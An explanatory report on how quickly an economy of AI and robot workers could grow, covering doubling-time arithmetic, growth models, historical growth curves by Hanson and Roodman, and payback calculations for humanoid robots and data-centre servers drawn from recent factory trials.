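# How fast could an economy of AI and robot workers grow? Doubling times, physical limits and reasons for holding back

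## What is a doubling time, and why does human labour set the pace of growth today?

An economy's doubling time is the time its output takes to double. The world economy has lately grown by about 3% a year, which gives a doubling time of about 23 years. Several economists and AI researchers have calculated what the figure could become if artificial intelligence (AI) and robots did all the work that people now do, including making more robots. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses official statistics on American industry to estimate a doubling time of roughly one year. The difference is mostly because today's economy can manufacture more machines but not more workers.

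### From growth rates to doubling times

An economy that grows by a fraction g each year is (1 + g)^T times its original size after T years. Setting that expression equal to 2 and taking logarithms gives the doubling time:

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Size after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23.4 years | 1.3 times |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 14 times |
| 100% | 1 year | 1,024 times |

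Some calculations use a continuous rate r, which compounds at every instant instead of once a year. The doubling time is then T = ln 2 / r, or about 0.69 / r. The two kinds of rate are nearly equal when growth is slow, but the gap widens as growth speeds up. A continuous rate of 0.69 a year doubles an economy in twelve months, but misreading it as 69% annual growth would give a doubling time of sixteen months.

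Growth far above today's rate is usually called explosive growth. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) sets the threshold at 30% a year for gross world product, the combined output of all countries, which is about ten times the present rate. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) tightens the definition by requiring world product to exceed 130% of its highest value in any earlier year, so that a rebound from a war or a pandemic does not count. The threshold is a convention, and nothing in the economics changes at 30%. Both definitions refer to output as statistical agencies measure it, which is not the same as the amount of stuff an economy makes.

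### Physical output and GDP

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the money value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a year. To compare one year with another, statisticians remove the effect of price changes and obtain real GDP. Its growth rate is an average of the growth rates of all the different goods, weighted by each good's share of spending, so real GDP is not a plain quantity like tonnes of steel. For example, if a good takes 20% of spending, a 1% rise in its quantity adds 0.2% to real GDP (Trammell 2026, *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*).

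Real GDP growth depends on each sector's share of spending, and those shares change. Suppose that manufactured goods account for 20% of spending and double in quantity every year, while services that people perform account for the other 80% and grow by 1%. Real GDP then grows by about 21%. If manufactured goods become so cheap that they account for only 2% of spending, real GDP grows by about 3%, even though factories still double their production every year.

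Trammell works through a starker case. An economy at first produces only food, and its output grows by 5% a year. Then someone invents string quartets, whose supply grows by 1% a year. As people get enough food, they spend more and more of their money on music, and measured growth sinks from 5% towards 1%, although nobody has less food than they would have had without the quartets. Trammell concludes that once general-purpose robots can build more of themselves, either prosperity or GDP could explode without the other. He does not treat this as a strong reason to expect slow GDP growth. In *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* (Trammell, 2025), he thought it much more likely than not that sufficiently advanced AI would eventually push world growth above 10% a year, the pace of the fastest East Asian catch-up booms.

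A milder version of the gap already exists in the AI industry. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates that American spending on computing for AI rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $219 billion in 2025, or about 144% a year. The amount of computing rose faster, by about 213% a year, because newer chips do more work per dollar. The paper's index of AI output, which also counts improvements in quality, rose by more than 2,000% a year. This last figure is the least certain because it depends on the assumption that scores on AI tests track economic value, a link Korinek and McKelvey describe as uncertain. The computing figure doesn't depend on that assumption, and it is enough to show a quantity growing faster than the money spent on it.

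Binder therefore forecasts physical output, meaning the quantity of goods, energy and structures. He does not convert it into GDP because machines producing everything, including more machines, would radically change the prices on which any conversion depends. He adds that military power and material abundance depend on how much gets built, whatever it costs. Combining quantities such as steel and electricity into one total requires choosing weights. But when every quantity grows at the same rate, any set of weights gives the same growth rate for the total, and Binder's steady growth rates describe such an economy. "Physical output doubles every year" is therefore a meaningful claim, but it does not mean that GDP grows by 100% a year.

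### Why machines without workers add less and less

Economists usually sort the sources of output into three. Labour is the work that people do. Capital is the produced equipment and structures that they work with, such as factories, machines and data centres. Productivity is how much output a given amount of labour and capital yields, and it rises with better technology and organisation. A production function ties the three together. The most common one, the Cobb-Douglas function, looks like this:

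Y = A × K^0.35 × L^0.65

Here Y is output, A productivity, K capital and L labour. The exponent 0.35 is the capital share, the fraction of income that goes to the owners of capital; wages make up the rest. (The exponent equals the share if competitive firms pay for each unit of an input what the last unit adds to output.) *Economic growth under transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2020), a survey of the theory, puts the capital share at about one third throughout the developed world and roughly constant over time.

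Doubling capital while keeping the same workers multiplies output by 2^0.35, or about 1.27, which is a 27% increase. Quadrupling capital raises output by 62%, and doubling output through capital alone would take about seven times as much capital. Doubling capital and labour together multiplies output by 2^0.35 × 2^0.65, which is exactly 2. Davidson illustrates why capital alone adds less by imagining a fixed workforce that is given more machines until everyone is fully occupied running them, after which another machine adds very little.

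If anything, the Cobb-Douglas function overstates how much extra capital raises output. It assumes an elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily one input can replace another, of one. Trammell and Korinek cite estimates well below that. With an elasticity of one half, for example, doubling capital raises output by 21%, and no number of machines can raise it by more than 54% unless labour grows too.

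Wear slows growth further, because losses from breakdowns and ageing rise in proportion to the number of machines, while output rises more slowly. Suppose an economy has capital worth three years of output, invests 20% of its output and loses 5% of its capital to wear each year. Replacing the worn-out capital takes 15% of output, leaving a quarter of the investment for expansion. If the workforce and productivity stay fixed, the capital stock in the Cobb-Douglas case slowly grows by about 56% and output by about 17%, at which point all investment goes on replacements and growth stops.

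In standard models, long-run growth has to come from more workers or higher productivity. Higher productivity has raised output per person in the most advanced economies by about 2% a year. More output does not bring more workers, because people in rich countries no longer have larger families when they prosper. Reinvesting much more than people do now also makes little sense. Binder points out that the United States consumes about four fifths of what it produces and spends most of the rest on replacing worn-out capital, because extra factories would have nobody to staff them.

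### What changes when workers can be manufactured

Suppose factories can make robots and the computers that control them, and that together these do everything a worker does. The economy can then accumulate labour just as it accumulates machines. Doubling the machines and the robot workers together doubles output, the larger output provides the resources for the next doubling, and a shortage of workers never causes diminishing returns.

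Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a later and shorter survey, reduce the case to one quantity: how many machines a machine can build in a year. Call it m. If the economy reinvests a fraction s of its output, and a fraction d of its machines wears out each year, the stock of machines grows at the continuous rate

r = s × m − d

Nothing on the right-hand side shrinks as the stock grows, so growth can continue at the same rate until something that factories can't make, such as land, runs short. If m is 0.8, d is 0.1 and the owners reinvest everything, the growth rate is 0.7 and the economy doubles in about a year. These values are illustrative; measuring the real ones takes detailed industrial data. Manufactured workers make fast growth possible, but the rate also depends on how much of the output the owners choose to reinvest. If they reinvest half,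 the economy doubles in 2.3 years, and if they reinvest only a fifth, it takes more than eleven.

There is good reason to think many would. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman, an independent researcher, observes that in ordinary growth models people keep investing until the return is too low to be worth the wait. Many would rather spend their money than invest it at a real return of 2%, but at 100% a lot of people would save, and they would soon have far more to reinvest.

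Erdil and Besiroglu model a Cobb-Douglas economy with American figures, in which technology is fixed and investment can buy AI workers as well as ordinary capital. Growth passes 30% a year if an AI system that does one person's work costs less than about $150,000 multiplied by s^(10/7), where s is again the share of output reinvested. They estimate this cost at $15,000, and at that price a saving rate of 20%, which is ordinary for a Western country, is enough. Growth is much faster than in the illustration above at the same saving rate because such workers would be extremely cheap for what they produce. But the result depends heavily on this cost. If it were ten times higher, the economy would have to reinvest all its output to reach 30%. The $15,000 also covers only computing power, based on a rough estimate of how much calculation a human brain performs, and not a robot body.

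None of this requires new inventions once the first capable machines exist. Binder acknowledges that this sounds odd to economists, because standard theory assumes that workers can't be manufactured and so concludes that the most advanced economies can grow only through new ideas. Trammell and Korinek's theoretical work similarly finds that automating production is enough by itself to raise growth dramatically, while automating research alone may not be. If machines also improved the technology, m would rise over time and each doubling would take less time than the last.

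### The assumption of full automation

All of this assumes full automation, meaning that machines can do every task needed to run and enlarge production at a competitive cost. The cost matters because an economy whose robots laid bricks for ten times a bricklayer's wage would still need bricklayers. The assumption covers mining, construction, machining, power generation, transport and the management of all these, but not everything that people do for one another. Binder argues that whether AI can replace doctors, lawyers or babysitters does not affect how fast the machine economy can grow, because that economy can expand without them. A few hard-to-automate tasks within production, however, could slow its growth.

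No existing technology can fully automate human work. Binder, whose estimate assumes full automation, writes that current AI systems are not close to doing all the work that people can do, and that his attempts to automate his own job have failed. This report is about what would follow from full automation, not when anyone will achieve it. A doubling time of one year is a rate that such an economy could reach, and does not imply that growth will be that fast in any particular decade.

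The premise also explains much of the gap between these estimates and conventional forecasts, most of which expect AI to add a few percentage points to growth at best. *The AI industrial explosion*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, argues that a forecast of slow growth implicitly assumes that full automation will not happen, and so is a claim about technology rather than economics. Shulman similarly reports that several economists he spoke to turned out to be assuming that the machines would still fail at many jobs. This explanation seems largely right for physical output, but it goes too far for GDP, since Trammell's string quartet example shows how measured growth could stay modest while the factories doubled every year.

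## How long has the world economy taken to double in the past?

Foragers took tens or hundreds of thousands of years to double their numbers, farming societies took about a thousand years to double their output, and the world economy now doubles in a little over twenty years. Some researchers extrapolate from this record to a further speed-up. Their extrapolations offer a check on calculations about AI and robots because they are based on history and don't depend on assumptions about what machines can do. They are also shaky, because most of the record has been reconstructed.

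### From foraging to industry

Before about 1800 nearly everyone lived close to subsistence, so economic historians estimate early world output by multiplying population by a subsistence income. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, multiplies 4 million people in 10,000 BCE by $400 each, in 1990 dollars, to get a world output of $1.6 billion. His series reaches $741 billion in 1820 and $73.6 trillion in 2019. The economist Robin Hanson goes back two million years in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) and fits two different curves to the data. Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, lists population estimates from 25,000 BCE onwards, which cover the end of the foraging era.

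| Era | Hanson's three-mode curve | Hanson's four-mode curve | Average from Jones's and Roodman's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 230,000 years | 58,000 years (population, 25,000–10,000 BCE) |
| Farming | 909 years | 860 years | 1,300 years (output, 10,000 BCE–1820) |
| Early industry | none | 58 years | |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 15 years | 30 years (output, 1820–2019) |

The 6.3 years in the bottom row is a projection rather than an observation. Hanson's three-mode curve would eventually settle at that doubling time, after a long transition out of the farming era.

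At current growth rates, the world economy would double in 20 to 23 years. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) says it grew by 3.5% in 2025 and forecasts 3.1% for 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026).

Other sources give doubling times from 15 to 25 years, mostly because a small difference in the growth rate makes a large difference to the doubling time. Doubling in 15 years takes growth of 4.7% a year, and doubling in 25 takes 2.8%. Part of the spread comes from the choice of years. Hanson's 15 years is for the twentieth century, including the long boom after the Second World War, whereas Roodman's series doubled between 2000 and 2019. The rest comes largely from how statisticians add countries together. The IMF's headline figure weights each country by what its income can buy at home. Converting incomes at market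 exchange rates instead gives poorer countries less weight, which lowers world growth because many of them have been growing faster than rich ones.

### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson treats history as a series of growth modes, each with its own fixed doubling time. His simpler curve adds up several exponentials:

output = a₁ × 2^(t/T₁) + a₂ × 2^(t/T₂) + …

Here t is time, each T is a doubling time and each a is a starting size. All the modes are present from the beginning, but a fast one starts too small to make a difference to the total. It keeps doubling at its own pace until it overtakes the rest. Early farming behaved somewhat like this, since farming populations grew for several millennia before they outnumbered foragers. Hanson chose the starting sizes and doubling times that bring the curve closest to 54 data points.

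Four modes fit the data well, but the one with a 58-year doubling time corresponds to nothing obvious in history. It seems to appear only because the Industrial Revolution was more gradual than a plain sum of modes allows. Hanson therefore prefers a curve that combines an old mode x and a new mode y as (x^a + y^a)^(1/a), where the power a sets how abrupt the transition is. A power of 1 gives the plain sum, a larger one gives a sharper transition, and one near zero gives a slow blend. The best-fitting power for the arrival of farming is 2.4, which makes sense because farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour. For industry it is 0.094, which makes sense because better farming freed workers for industry and industrial technology improved farming.

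Hanson bases the forecast on the ratios between doubling times. On the preferred curve, industry doubles about 144 times as fast as farming, and farming about 246 times as fast as foraging. He takes a third ratio from the period before humans, when the size of the largest animal brains doubled roughly every 34 million years, about 150 times more slowly than the foraging economy. If the next mode is faster than industry by one of these three factors, its doubling time will be between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. In the abstract of another version of the paper, Hanson says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time measured in days. He proposes that a faster mode has not started already because each mode may need an economy of a certain size, density or level of technology.

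The two-week figure depends heavily on the choice of curve. The four-mode version fits almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% against 1.7%, and applying the same reasoning to it gives a next doubling time of 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years. When Hanson refitted both curves using only data up to 1900, the four-mode curve also predicted the following century's growth better. Output grew 37-fold, compared with predictions of 35-fold from the four-mode curve and 22-fold from the preferred curve.

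The preferred curve also predicted recent growth poorly. On it, industry overtakes the older mode in 2020, when the growth rate is the average of the two modes' rates, giving a doubling time of about twelve and a half years. The actual doubling time is more than twenty years. Hanson's dates for the next transition are even less precise. If the industrial mode had lasted for as much growth as foraging or farming did, it would have ended in 1976 or 1996. Counting the growth differently moves the date to 2067, 2075 or 2120.

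### Roodman's accelerating curve

Roodman, who did this work at the foundation Open Philanthropy, fits one rule to the whole period from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The larger the economy, the faster it grows:

growth rate = s × Y^B

Here Y is world output, s is a constant and B measures how strongly size raises growth. The technical paper, Roodman (2020), *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, estimates B at 0.55. Each doubling of output therefore raises the growth rate by 46%, so the next doubling takes about 68% as long. If one takes ten years, the next takes 6.8, the one after that 4.7, and so on. Infinitely many such doublings fit into about 32 years, so the curve reaches infinite output on a definite date.

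Roodman hoped to soften this result by adding random shocks, so that a plague or a lucky invention would shift everything after it. He simulated thousands of alternative histories, and the real one stays mostly between their 40th and 60th percentiles. But the shocks made almost no difference to the result. Starting from 2019, the median path becomes infinite in 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side, and the chance of no explosion is about 1 in 10^69. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, a forum post, restates the model's prediction as an even chance of growth of at least 30% a year by 2043.

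Roodman does not believe that output will become infinite, which would break the laws of physics. His equations treat invention as a stream of infinitely small steps that spread around the world instantly, whereas real inventions take time to adopt. The equations also leave out natural resources. In a further simulation he added a stock of resources that production uses up, and output rose sharply and then collapsed. He takes the infinite result as a sign that an economy of this kind is unstable and might spike or plunge. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, apparently as a joke, used the same sort of curve to predict an infinite world population on Friday 13 November 2026, but population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved.

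World output has also fallen below the curve. For output to reach infinity in 2047, the doubling that began in 2019 would have to take about nine years, less than half as long as it will take at present growth rates. Roodman compared each stretch of history with the predictions of a model fitted only to earlier data. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the model's predictions, and every figure since 1990 was low. A burst in the nineteenth century followed by slower, steadier growth looks more like a step than a smooth acceleration.

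### More people, more ideas

Neither curve explains why growth should speed up. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993) proposes a two-part explanation. First, everyone can use the same idea at once, since one village can copy another's plough without taking it away. Twice as many people, each as inventive as before, will therefore improve everyone's technology twice as fast. Second, for most of history better technology increased the population rather than income per person.

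In a simple version of the model, output is A × N^(1−α), where A is technology, N is population and α reflects the limited supply of land. If population always expands until each person has just enough to live on, N is proportional to A^(1/α), so population grows 1/α times as fast as technology. Technology grows at a rate proportional to N. The population growth rate is then proportional to population, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. Kremer finds that this relationship holds over most of history. He also finds that among societies with no contact with one another, those that started with more people later had faster technological change. This comparison is the more persuasive test because it doesn't rest on a single series of world totals.

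The loop ended when richer people stopped having larger families, a change known as the demographic transition. In the United States, population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while incomes rose enormously. Davidson uses this transition to explain why growth accelerated for as long as extra output led to extra people, and why growth per person in the leading economies has been roughly constant for the 150 years since.

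AI workers would restore the feedback loop, because extra output could once again pay for extra workers, including researchers. Roodman illustrates how quickly growth then accelerates. Doubling the workers, machines and skills doubles output, and doubling technology as well quadruples it. Four times the output pays for four times the investment, which triples every input in the next round and multiplies output by nine.

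The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* objects that such models depend on one parameter having an exact value. Once machines do all the work, output depends on capital raised to some power. If that power is exactly 1, fast growth can go on indefinitely. If it is slightly lower, growth eventually fades, and if it is higher, growth accelerates toward infinite output. The objection is correct about the very long run but matters much less over the first several doublings. With a power of 0.95, an economy with a thousand times as much capital would still produce about 70% as much per machine as it did at the start. Steady growth needs a special assumption too. Roodman points out that standard models produce it only because economists assume that population and technology grow at fixed rates, unaffected by output.

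### What changed in England

The best evidence on how one of these transitions happened comes from England. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) estimates productivity there from 1250 to 1870, mainly from wages and population, which are among the best-recorded figures for the period. Between 1300 and 1450 plagues halved the population, and wages rose because each remaining worker had more land. The population then recovered and wages fell. By 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300, so technology could not have improved in the meantime, or the same number of people would have earned more. Later in the seventeenth century wages began to rise above the level implied by the earlier link between wages and population.

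Bouscasse and colleagues conclude that productivity did not grow before 1600. It then grew by about 2% a decade until 1800 and by about 5% a decade between 1810 and 1860. Even the higher rate would take 140 years to double productivity, which seems far too slow for an industrial revolution. Their explanation is that land became less of a constraint on the economy. Before 1760, 1% more land would have raised output by about 0.54%. By 1860 it would have raised output by only 0.29%, because steam engines ran on coal and so energy no longer required large areas of land. If the researchers assume instead that land mattered as much as before, the same data imply productivity growth of 16% a decade.

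A large part of the Industrial Revolution was therefore a decline in the importance of an input that nobody could multiply. Full automation would similarly make labour less important. The parallel supports the idea that growth can jump when a scarce input stops mattering, though in England the process took a century and was incomplete.

The English record gives weaker support to the feedback loop between people and ideas. Productivity began to rise when the population was no larger than it had been three centuries earlier. Bouscasse and colleagues suggest other causes, such as the Reformation, the decline of feudalism, printing and the spread of literacy, and wider trade. They also find that population responded slowly to prosperity. A doubling of real incomes added only 3 to 6 percentage points to population growth per decade. These findings don't refute Kremer, because his mechanism works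 globally, with ideas crossing borders, and the very slow progress that his data imply for 1200 to 1500 is within the range of the English estimates.

### The fastest national growth

Individual countries have doubled their output much faster than the world has. China has had the longest boom of any large economy. According to its official statistics, output grew roughly 10% a year for three decades from about 1980, doubling about every seven years. Japan grew almost as fast from the mid-1950s to the early 1970s.

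Both were catching up with richer countries, so they could adopt technology that those countries had spent a century developing, move workers from farms into factories, and invest a large share of their income in roads, machines and power stations that were still in obvious shortage. These opportunities run out as the gap narrows. Roodman therefore treats such rapid growth as transitional, and notes that it was in Japan. The United States, which has long been at or near the technological frontier, has averaged growth of 1.7% a year per person since 1820.

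These booms show that people can double a country's factories and infrastructure in about seven years using existing technology, which is also how a fully automated economy could grow at first. They are not evidence that a leading economy can grow by 10% a year through invention.

### How much can the record support?

The early data are weak, and the studies are not independent. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a background paper for the book *What We Owe the Future*, points out that Angus Maddison's widely used series draws heavily on Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones for everything before 1500. Hanson and Kremer also rely on them. McEvedy and Jones wrote that they "haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Hanson's foraging mode rests on even less evidence, a population of about 10,000 people two million years ago and 500,000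 around 750,000 BCE. In a later blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*, he concedes that the data on foragers and early farmers are pretty poor, though he still expects that within about a century the economy will enter a mode in which output doubles every month or faster.

Where the figures are somewhat better, they follow neither curve closely. DeLong (1998), whose output series Hanson used, gives a world population of 50 million in 1000 BCE, 170 million in the year 1, 265 million in 1000, 425 million in 1500 and 720 million in 1750. The population's doubling time lengthened from about 570 years in the last millennium BCE to about 1,560 in the first millennium CE, then shortened to about 730 between 1000 and 1500 and 330 between 1500 and 1750. In a single farming mode the doubling time would have stayed constant, and in a smooth acceleration it would have kept shortening.

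The sample is also tiny. History contains two transitions between economic modes, from foraging to farming and from farming to industry, and Hanson gets a third only by counting the growth of animal brains as economic growth. Three ratios that happen to be similar are a weak basis for predicting a fourth, especially when the four-mode curve yields quite different ratios.

A more serious problem is that growth in the most advanced economies has not accelerated for over a century. Electricity, cars, computers and the internet did not raise American growth per person much above its long-run average, and growth in total output has slowed because the population is growing more slowly. Defenders of the accelerating view reply that growth should stop accelerating once higher output no longer leads to more people, and so to more ideas. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* argues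 that in the most plausible models new ideas become harder to find, so population has to keep growing just to hold the growth rate steady. These models are consistent with the lack of acceleration since 1880, and they still predict acceleration if output starts to create more workers again. Roodman adds that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, and that a century of steady growth could be a pause.

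The argument that the loop broke is convincing, but it undermines the curve it is meant to defend. The curve assumes that extra output still produces extra people. If that stopped being true more than a century ago, the curve cannot predict when growth will next explode, and 2047 should not count as a forecast. It is still reasonable to claim that growth sped up while output could create more workers, and that it might do so again if AI made that possible.

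Davidson also argues, without relying on a model, that growth has sped up greatly over history for reasons nobody fully understands, so it would be overconfident to rule out another increase. *A note on historical economic growth*, from the blog Cold Takes, observes that the modern era is by far the shortest and fastest, and that either continuous acceleration or a new growth mode could explain this. Either way, today's rate has lasted for only a small fraction of human history. That is a good reason not to assume that 3% growth is permanent, but it doesn't help in choosing between a doubling time of two weeks, one year or ten.

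## How quickly could a machine that works around the clock pay for itself?

A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year. A year has 8,760 hours, so a machine that matched one person's pace and never stopped would do the work of 4.4 employees. Its payback time is how long it must work before the value of its work equals its purchase price. Binder and Shulman both arrive at payback times of weeks, but robots now in use take far longer to earn back their price. An economy also takes longer to double than its robots take to pay for themselves, so payback times of weeks wouldn't be enough to show that the whole economy could double within months.

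### Three payback calculations

Binder considers a humanoid robot that costs $30,000 and does the work of someone who costs $30 an hour. The robot pays for itself after $30,000 / $30 = 1,000 hours of work, which takes about six weeks if it works all 168 hours of the week. Binder estimates that a humanoid would cost $30,000 if it were produced at the volumes of the car industry, since humanoids and cars need similar motors, batteries, electronics and sensors.

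The calculation leaves out electricity, which hardly matters. A robot that draws one kilowatt uses about $900 worth a year at ten cents a kilowatt-hour, and does $263,000 worth of work. The computer that controls the robot matters more, because it adds about $14,000 at the data-centre prices given below and lengthens the payback time to nearly nine weeks.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman uses the example of office work at $100 an hour, a wage that millions of Americans exceed. Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used to run AI models, costs about $30,000, and he thinks it performs roughly as many calculations per second as a human brain. If one chip can do one such person's work, it pays for itself in 300 hours, or twelve and a half days of continuous work. The H100 has much less memory than a brain, so a very large model would not fit on one chip. Shulman suggests spreading the model over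 a thousand chips and running it thousands of times as often as a brain would. A buyer would then need all thousand chips, but together they could do the work of many people.

Binder has also worked out the cost of a whole data centre. A server with eight chips costs $275,000, and its share of the building, cooling, power supply and networking brings the total to $425,000. The server performs 30 × 10^15 calculations per second, and he assumes that matching a brain takes 10^15. Running non-stop, each brain's worth of computing covers 4.4 people who work 2,000 hours a year, so the server replaces about 130 of them. At $70,000 each, their work is worth $9.1 million a year:

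$425,000 / $9.1 million a year = 0.047 years, or 17 days

Binder says the machine would pay for itself in about a week, but his inputs give about two and a half weeks. Even the server alone, without the building and the rest of the data centre, would take eleven days. The error does not affect his growth estimates, because his model of the economy uses the correct ratio of about five cents of data-centre capital for each dollar of yearly wages.

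### How much the inputs matter

The robot calculation can be written as

payback time in weeks = P / (w × v × h)

where P is the price, w the hourly cost of the person replaced, v the robot's speed relative to that person and h its working hours per week. The table starts with Binder's robot and changes one input at a time.

| Change | Payback time |
|---|---|
| None | 6 weeks |
| Half the speed of a person | 12 weeks |
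| Price of $100,000 | 20 weeks |
| One 40-hour shift a week | 25 weeks |
| Replaces a worker who costs $5 an hour | 36 weeks |
| All four changes together | 19 years |

Each change alone leaves the payback time under a year, but their effects multiply, and together they make the robot worthless as an investment.

Breakdowns reduce a robot's working hours and take up other people's time. If a robot gets stuck once an hour and someone needs three minutes to free it, that takes 5% of a worker's time. If it gets stuck every six minutes, freeing it takes half of the worker's time. The robot must also last long enough to pay for itself.

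For office work, the most uncertain input is how much computing one worker's job takes. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared several ways of estimating it. One method counts the calculations needed to model the brain's mechanisms closely enough to reproduce its abilities. Another scales up from a part of the brain that artificial systems can already approximate, such as the retina. A third uses the brain's energy supply and the laws of physics to set an upper limit.

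Carlsmith finds estimates from 10^13 to 10^17 calculations per second plausible. He thinks 10^15 is more likely than not to be enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed. At 10^13, Binder's server would replace 13,000 people and pay for itself in about four hours. At 10^17, it would replace 1.3 people and take 4.6 years, about as long as a server usually stays in service. The two-and-a-half-week figure is therefore in the middle of a very wide range. Carlsmith also warns that a computer needs enough memory, fast access to it and the right software, which may be very hard to create. Assuming full automation means assuming that the software exists, but it doesn't determine how much computing the software will need.

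### What robots cost and how well they work

The average price of a humanoid robot from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree fell from about $82,600 in 2023 to about $23,000 in 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming—sooner than you think*. Binder cites a price of $13,500 for Unitree's child-size G1 and a reported target of $20,000 for Tesla's full-size Optimus. Factory systems cost more, at 2.2 to 4.9 million Czech koruna (roughly $100,000 to $230,000), according to a study cited in Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi*.

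Most robots are still slower than people. Jacobs reports in *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans* that the Chinese company UBTech says its Walker S2 is 30 to 50% as productive as a human worker and aims for 80% by 2027. The current figure applies only to certain tasks, such as stacking boxes and checking quality. An analyst quoted in Infostart's *Csalódást okoztak a humanoid robotok, de tömegével gyártják őket* (2026), a Hungarian report on the same robots, argues that 80% could be enough because robots need no breaks or holidays. A robot that never stopped would need only 23% of a person's hourly productivity to match one full-time employee over a year.

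Epoch AI, a research organisation, similarly argues that robots are typically three to ten times slower than people but make up for it by working 20 hours a day. This is true only of the faster robots. Over a year of 20-hour days, a robot three times slower than a person does about 2,400 hours' worth of human work, more than one employee does, while a robot ten times slower does 730 hours' worth, about a third of what an employee does.

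Robots in factories have not come close to such hours. The best-known trial took place at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where humanoids loaded sheet-metal parts for welding. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, the robot maker's own account, reports more than 1,250 hours of work and 90,000 parts loaded over 11 months. The robots therefore worked about 16% of the time. If they matched the speed of a person paid $30 an hour, their work would have been worth about $37,500. That would cover the price of Binder's robot, but after most of a year instead of six weeks, and it would not cover a $100,000 system.

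It is unclear whether the robots matched a person's speed. Figure's target was to load three parts in each 84-second cycle, but 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours works out at one cycle every 150 seconds. The robots may have spent some of that time waiting for the rest of the production line. Assembly Magazine notes that Figure did not publish results for its speed, accuracy and intervention targets. Figure does say that the forearm failed most often. According to Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *Retooling & Maintenance at BMW*, BMW was satisfied enough to plan a second use, in which Figure's next model would sort parts in logistics.

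At ZhaoFeng, a Chinese maker of wheel bearings, about a dozen humanoid robots load parts. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* reports that the robots take 35 to 40 seconds per load, while a skilled worker takes about 15. In a year they ran for around 1,000 hours and helped produce over 60,000 parts. The 1,000 hours appear to be the total for all the robots combined, because 60,000 loads at that pace take only about 600 hours. If so, each robot worked about 80 hours that year. Their success rate is above 98%, which at that pace still allows up to about two failures per robot per hour.

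Robots can beat people at some narrow tasks. People's Daily Online's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes a robot called the G2 that taps holes in seat-belt parts in as little as 12.9 seconds, compared with 18 for a worker. Its manufacturer says that in another trial the G2 completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error. But one good shift is weak evidence of reliability, because a robot that failed every three hours on average would still get through eight hours without a failure about one time in fourteen.

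The same article reports that Aitu, which makes robots that handle fabric for sewing machines, expects its robot to pay for itself in about 18 months. That is 13 times as long as Binder's figure, and low wages could account for much of the gap. A $30,000 robot that worked non-stop at half a person's speed, replacing someone who cost $5 an hour, would pay for itself in about 16 months. Aitu's robots still do only single steps of the process, and the company's general manager says they can't run a whole production line without people.

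Nobody has publicly documented a humanoid paying for itself on a factory line, according to Centrum.cz. The study it cites expects payback in under a year in labour-intensive plants once prices drop to about 1.3 million koruna (roughly $60,000) by the end of the decade. PYMNTS's *Humanoid Robot Makers Track Output but Not Payback* describes a measure from the Chinese company AGIBOT that multiplies the number of active robots by the hours they work without help and by their output relative to a benchmark. Combined with prices and wages, such a measure would provide most of the inputs for the payback formula.

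Unfamiliar places are harder for robots than factory workstations. In *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, Salvador (2026) reports that Figure's robots completed 56% of trials of jobs such as folding towels and making beds in 30 homes that were new to them. A model trained without Figure's data on human behaviour completed 9%. Even the better robots failed almost half the time, so they still need someone nearby.

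Binder's calculation assumes that robots can already do the work, so these results don't refute it. But they show that its assumptions about what robots can do are further from reality than its assumption about their price. The cheapest humanoids already cost less than $30,000, but none of these trials shows a robot doing varied work at a person's pace day and night.

### The cost of a completed task

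For office work, an hourly comparison can mislead because some attempts fail. The cost of a completed task is

(cost of an attempt + cost of checking it) / success rate

Suppose an AI attempt costs $1 and succeeds half the time. If checking is free, each completed task costs $2. If a person who earns $100 an hour spends 15 minutes checking each attempt, the cost per completed task rises to $52. Cheaper computing would hardly reduce that figure, but more reliable AI would reduce it a lot.

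Binder says that AI is typically far cheaper than people at work it can already do, such as transcription, routine translation and writing short one-off programs. He gives no measured costs, but the claim is plausible for these tasks because mistakes often do little harm or are easy to spot. AI's low cost on such tasks is much weaker evidence about the cost of running a factory or designing a machine. Binder replies that the cost of any given level of AI ability falls rapidly. Even if the first AI able to do all human work cost as much as people do, he expects it to cost a fraction as much within a year.

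### Why payback time is not doubling time

Suppose a robot earns back its price in six weeks and its owner spends all the earnings on more robots. With continuous reinvestment, the doubling time is the payback time multiplied by ln 2. If earnings and prices stayed the same, which they would not, the number of robots would double in about four weeks and grow about 6,000-fold in a year.

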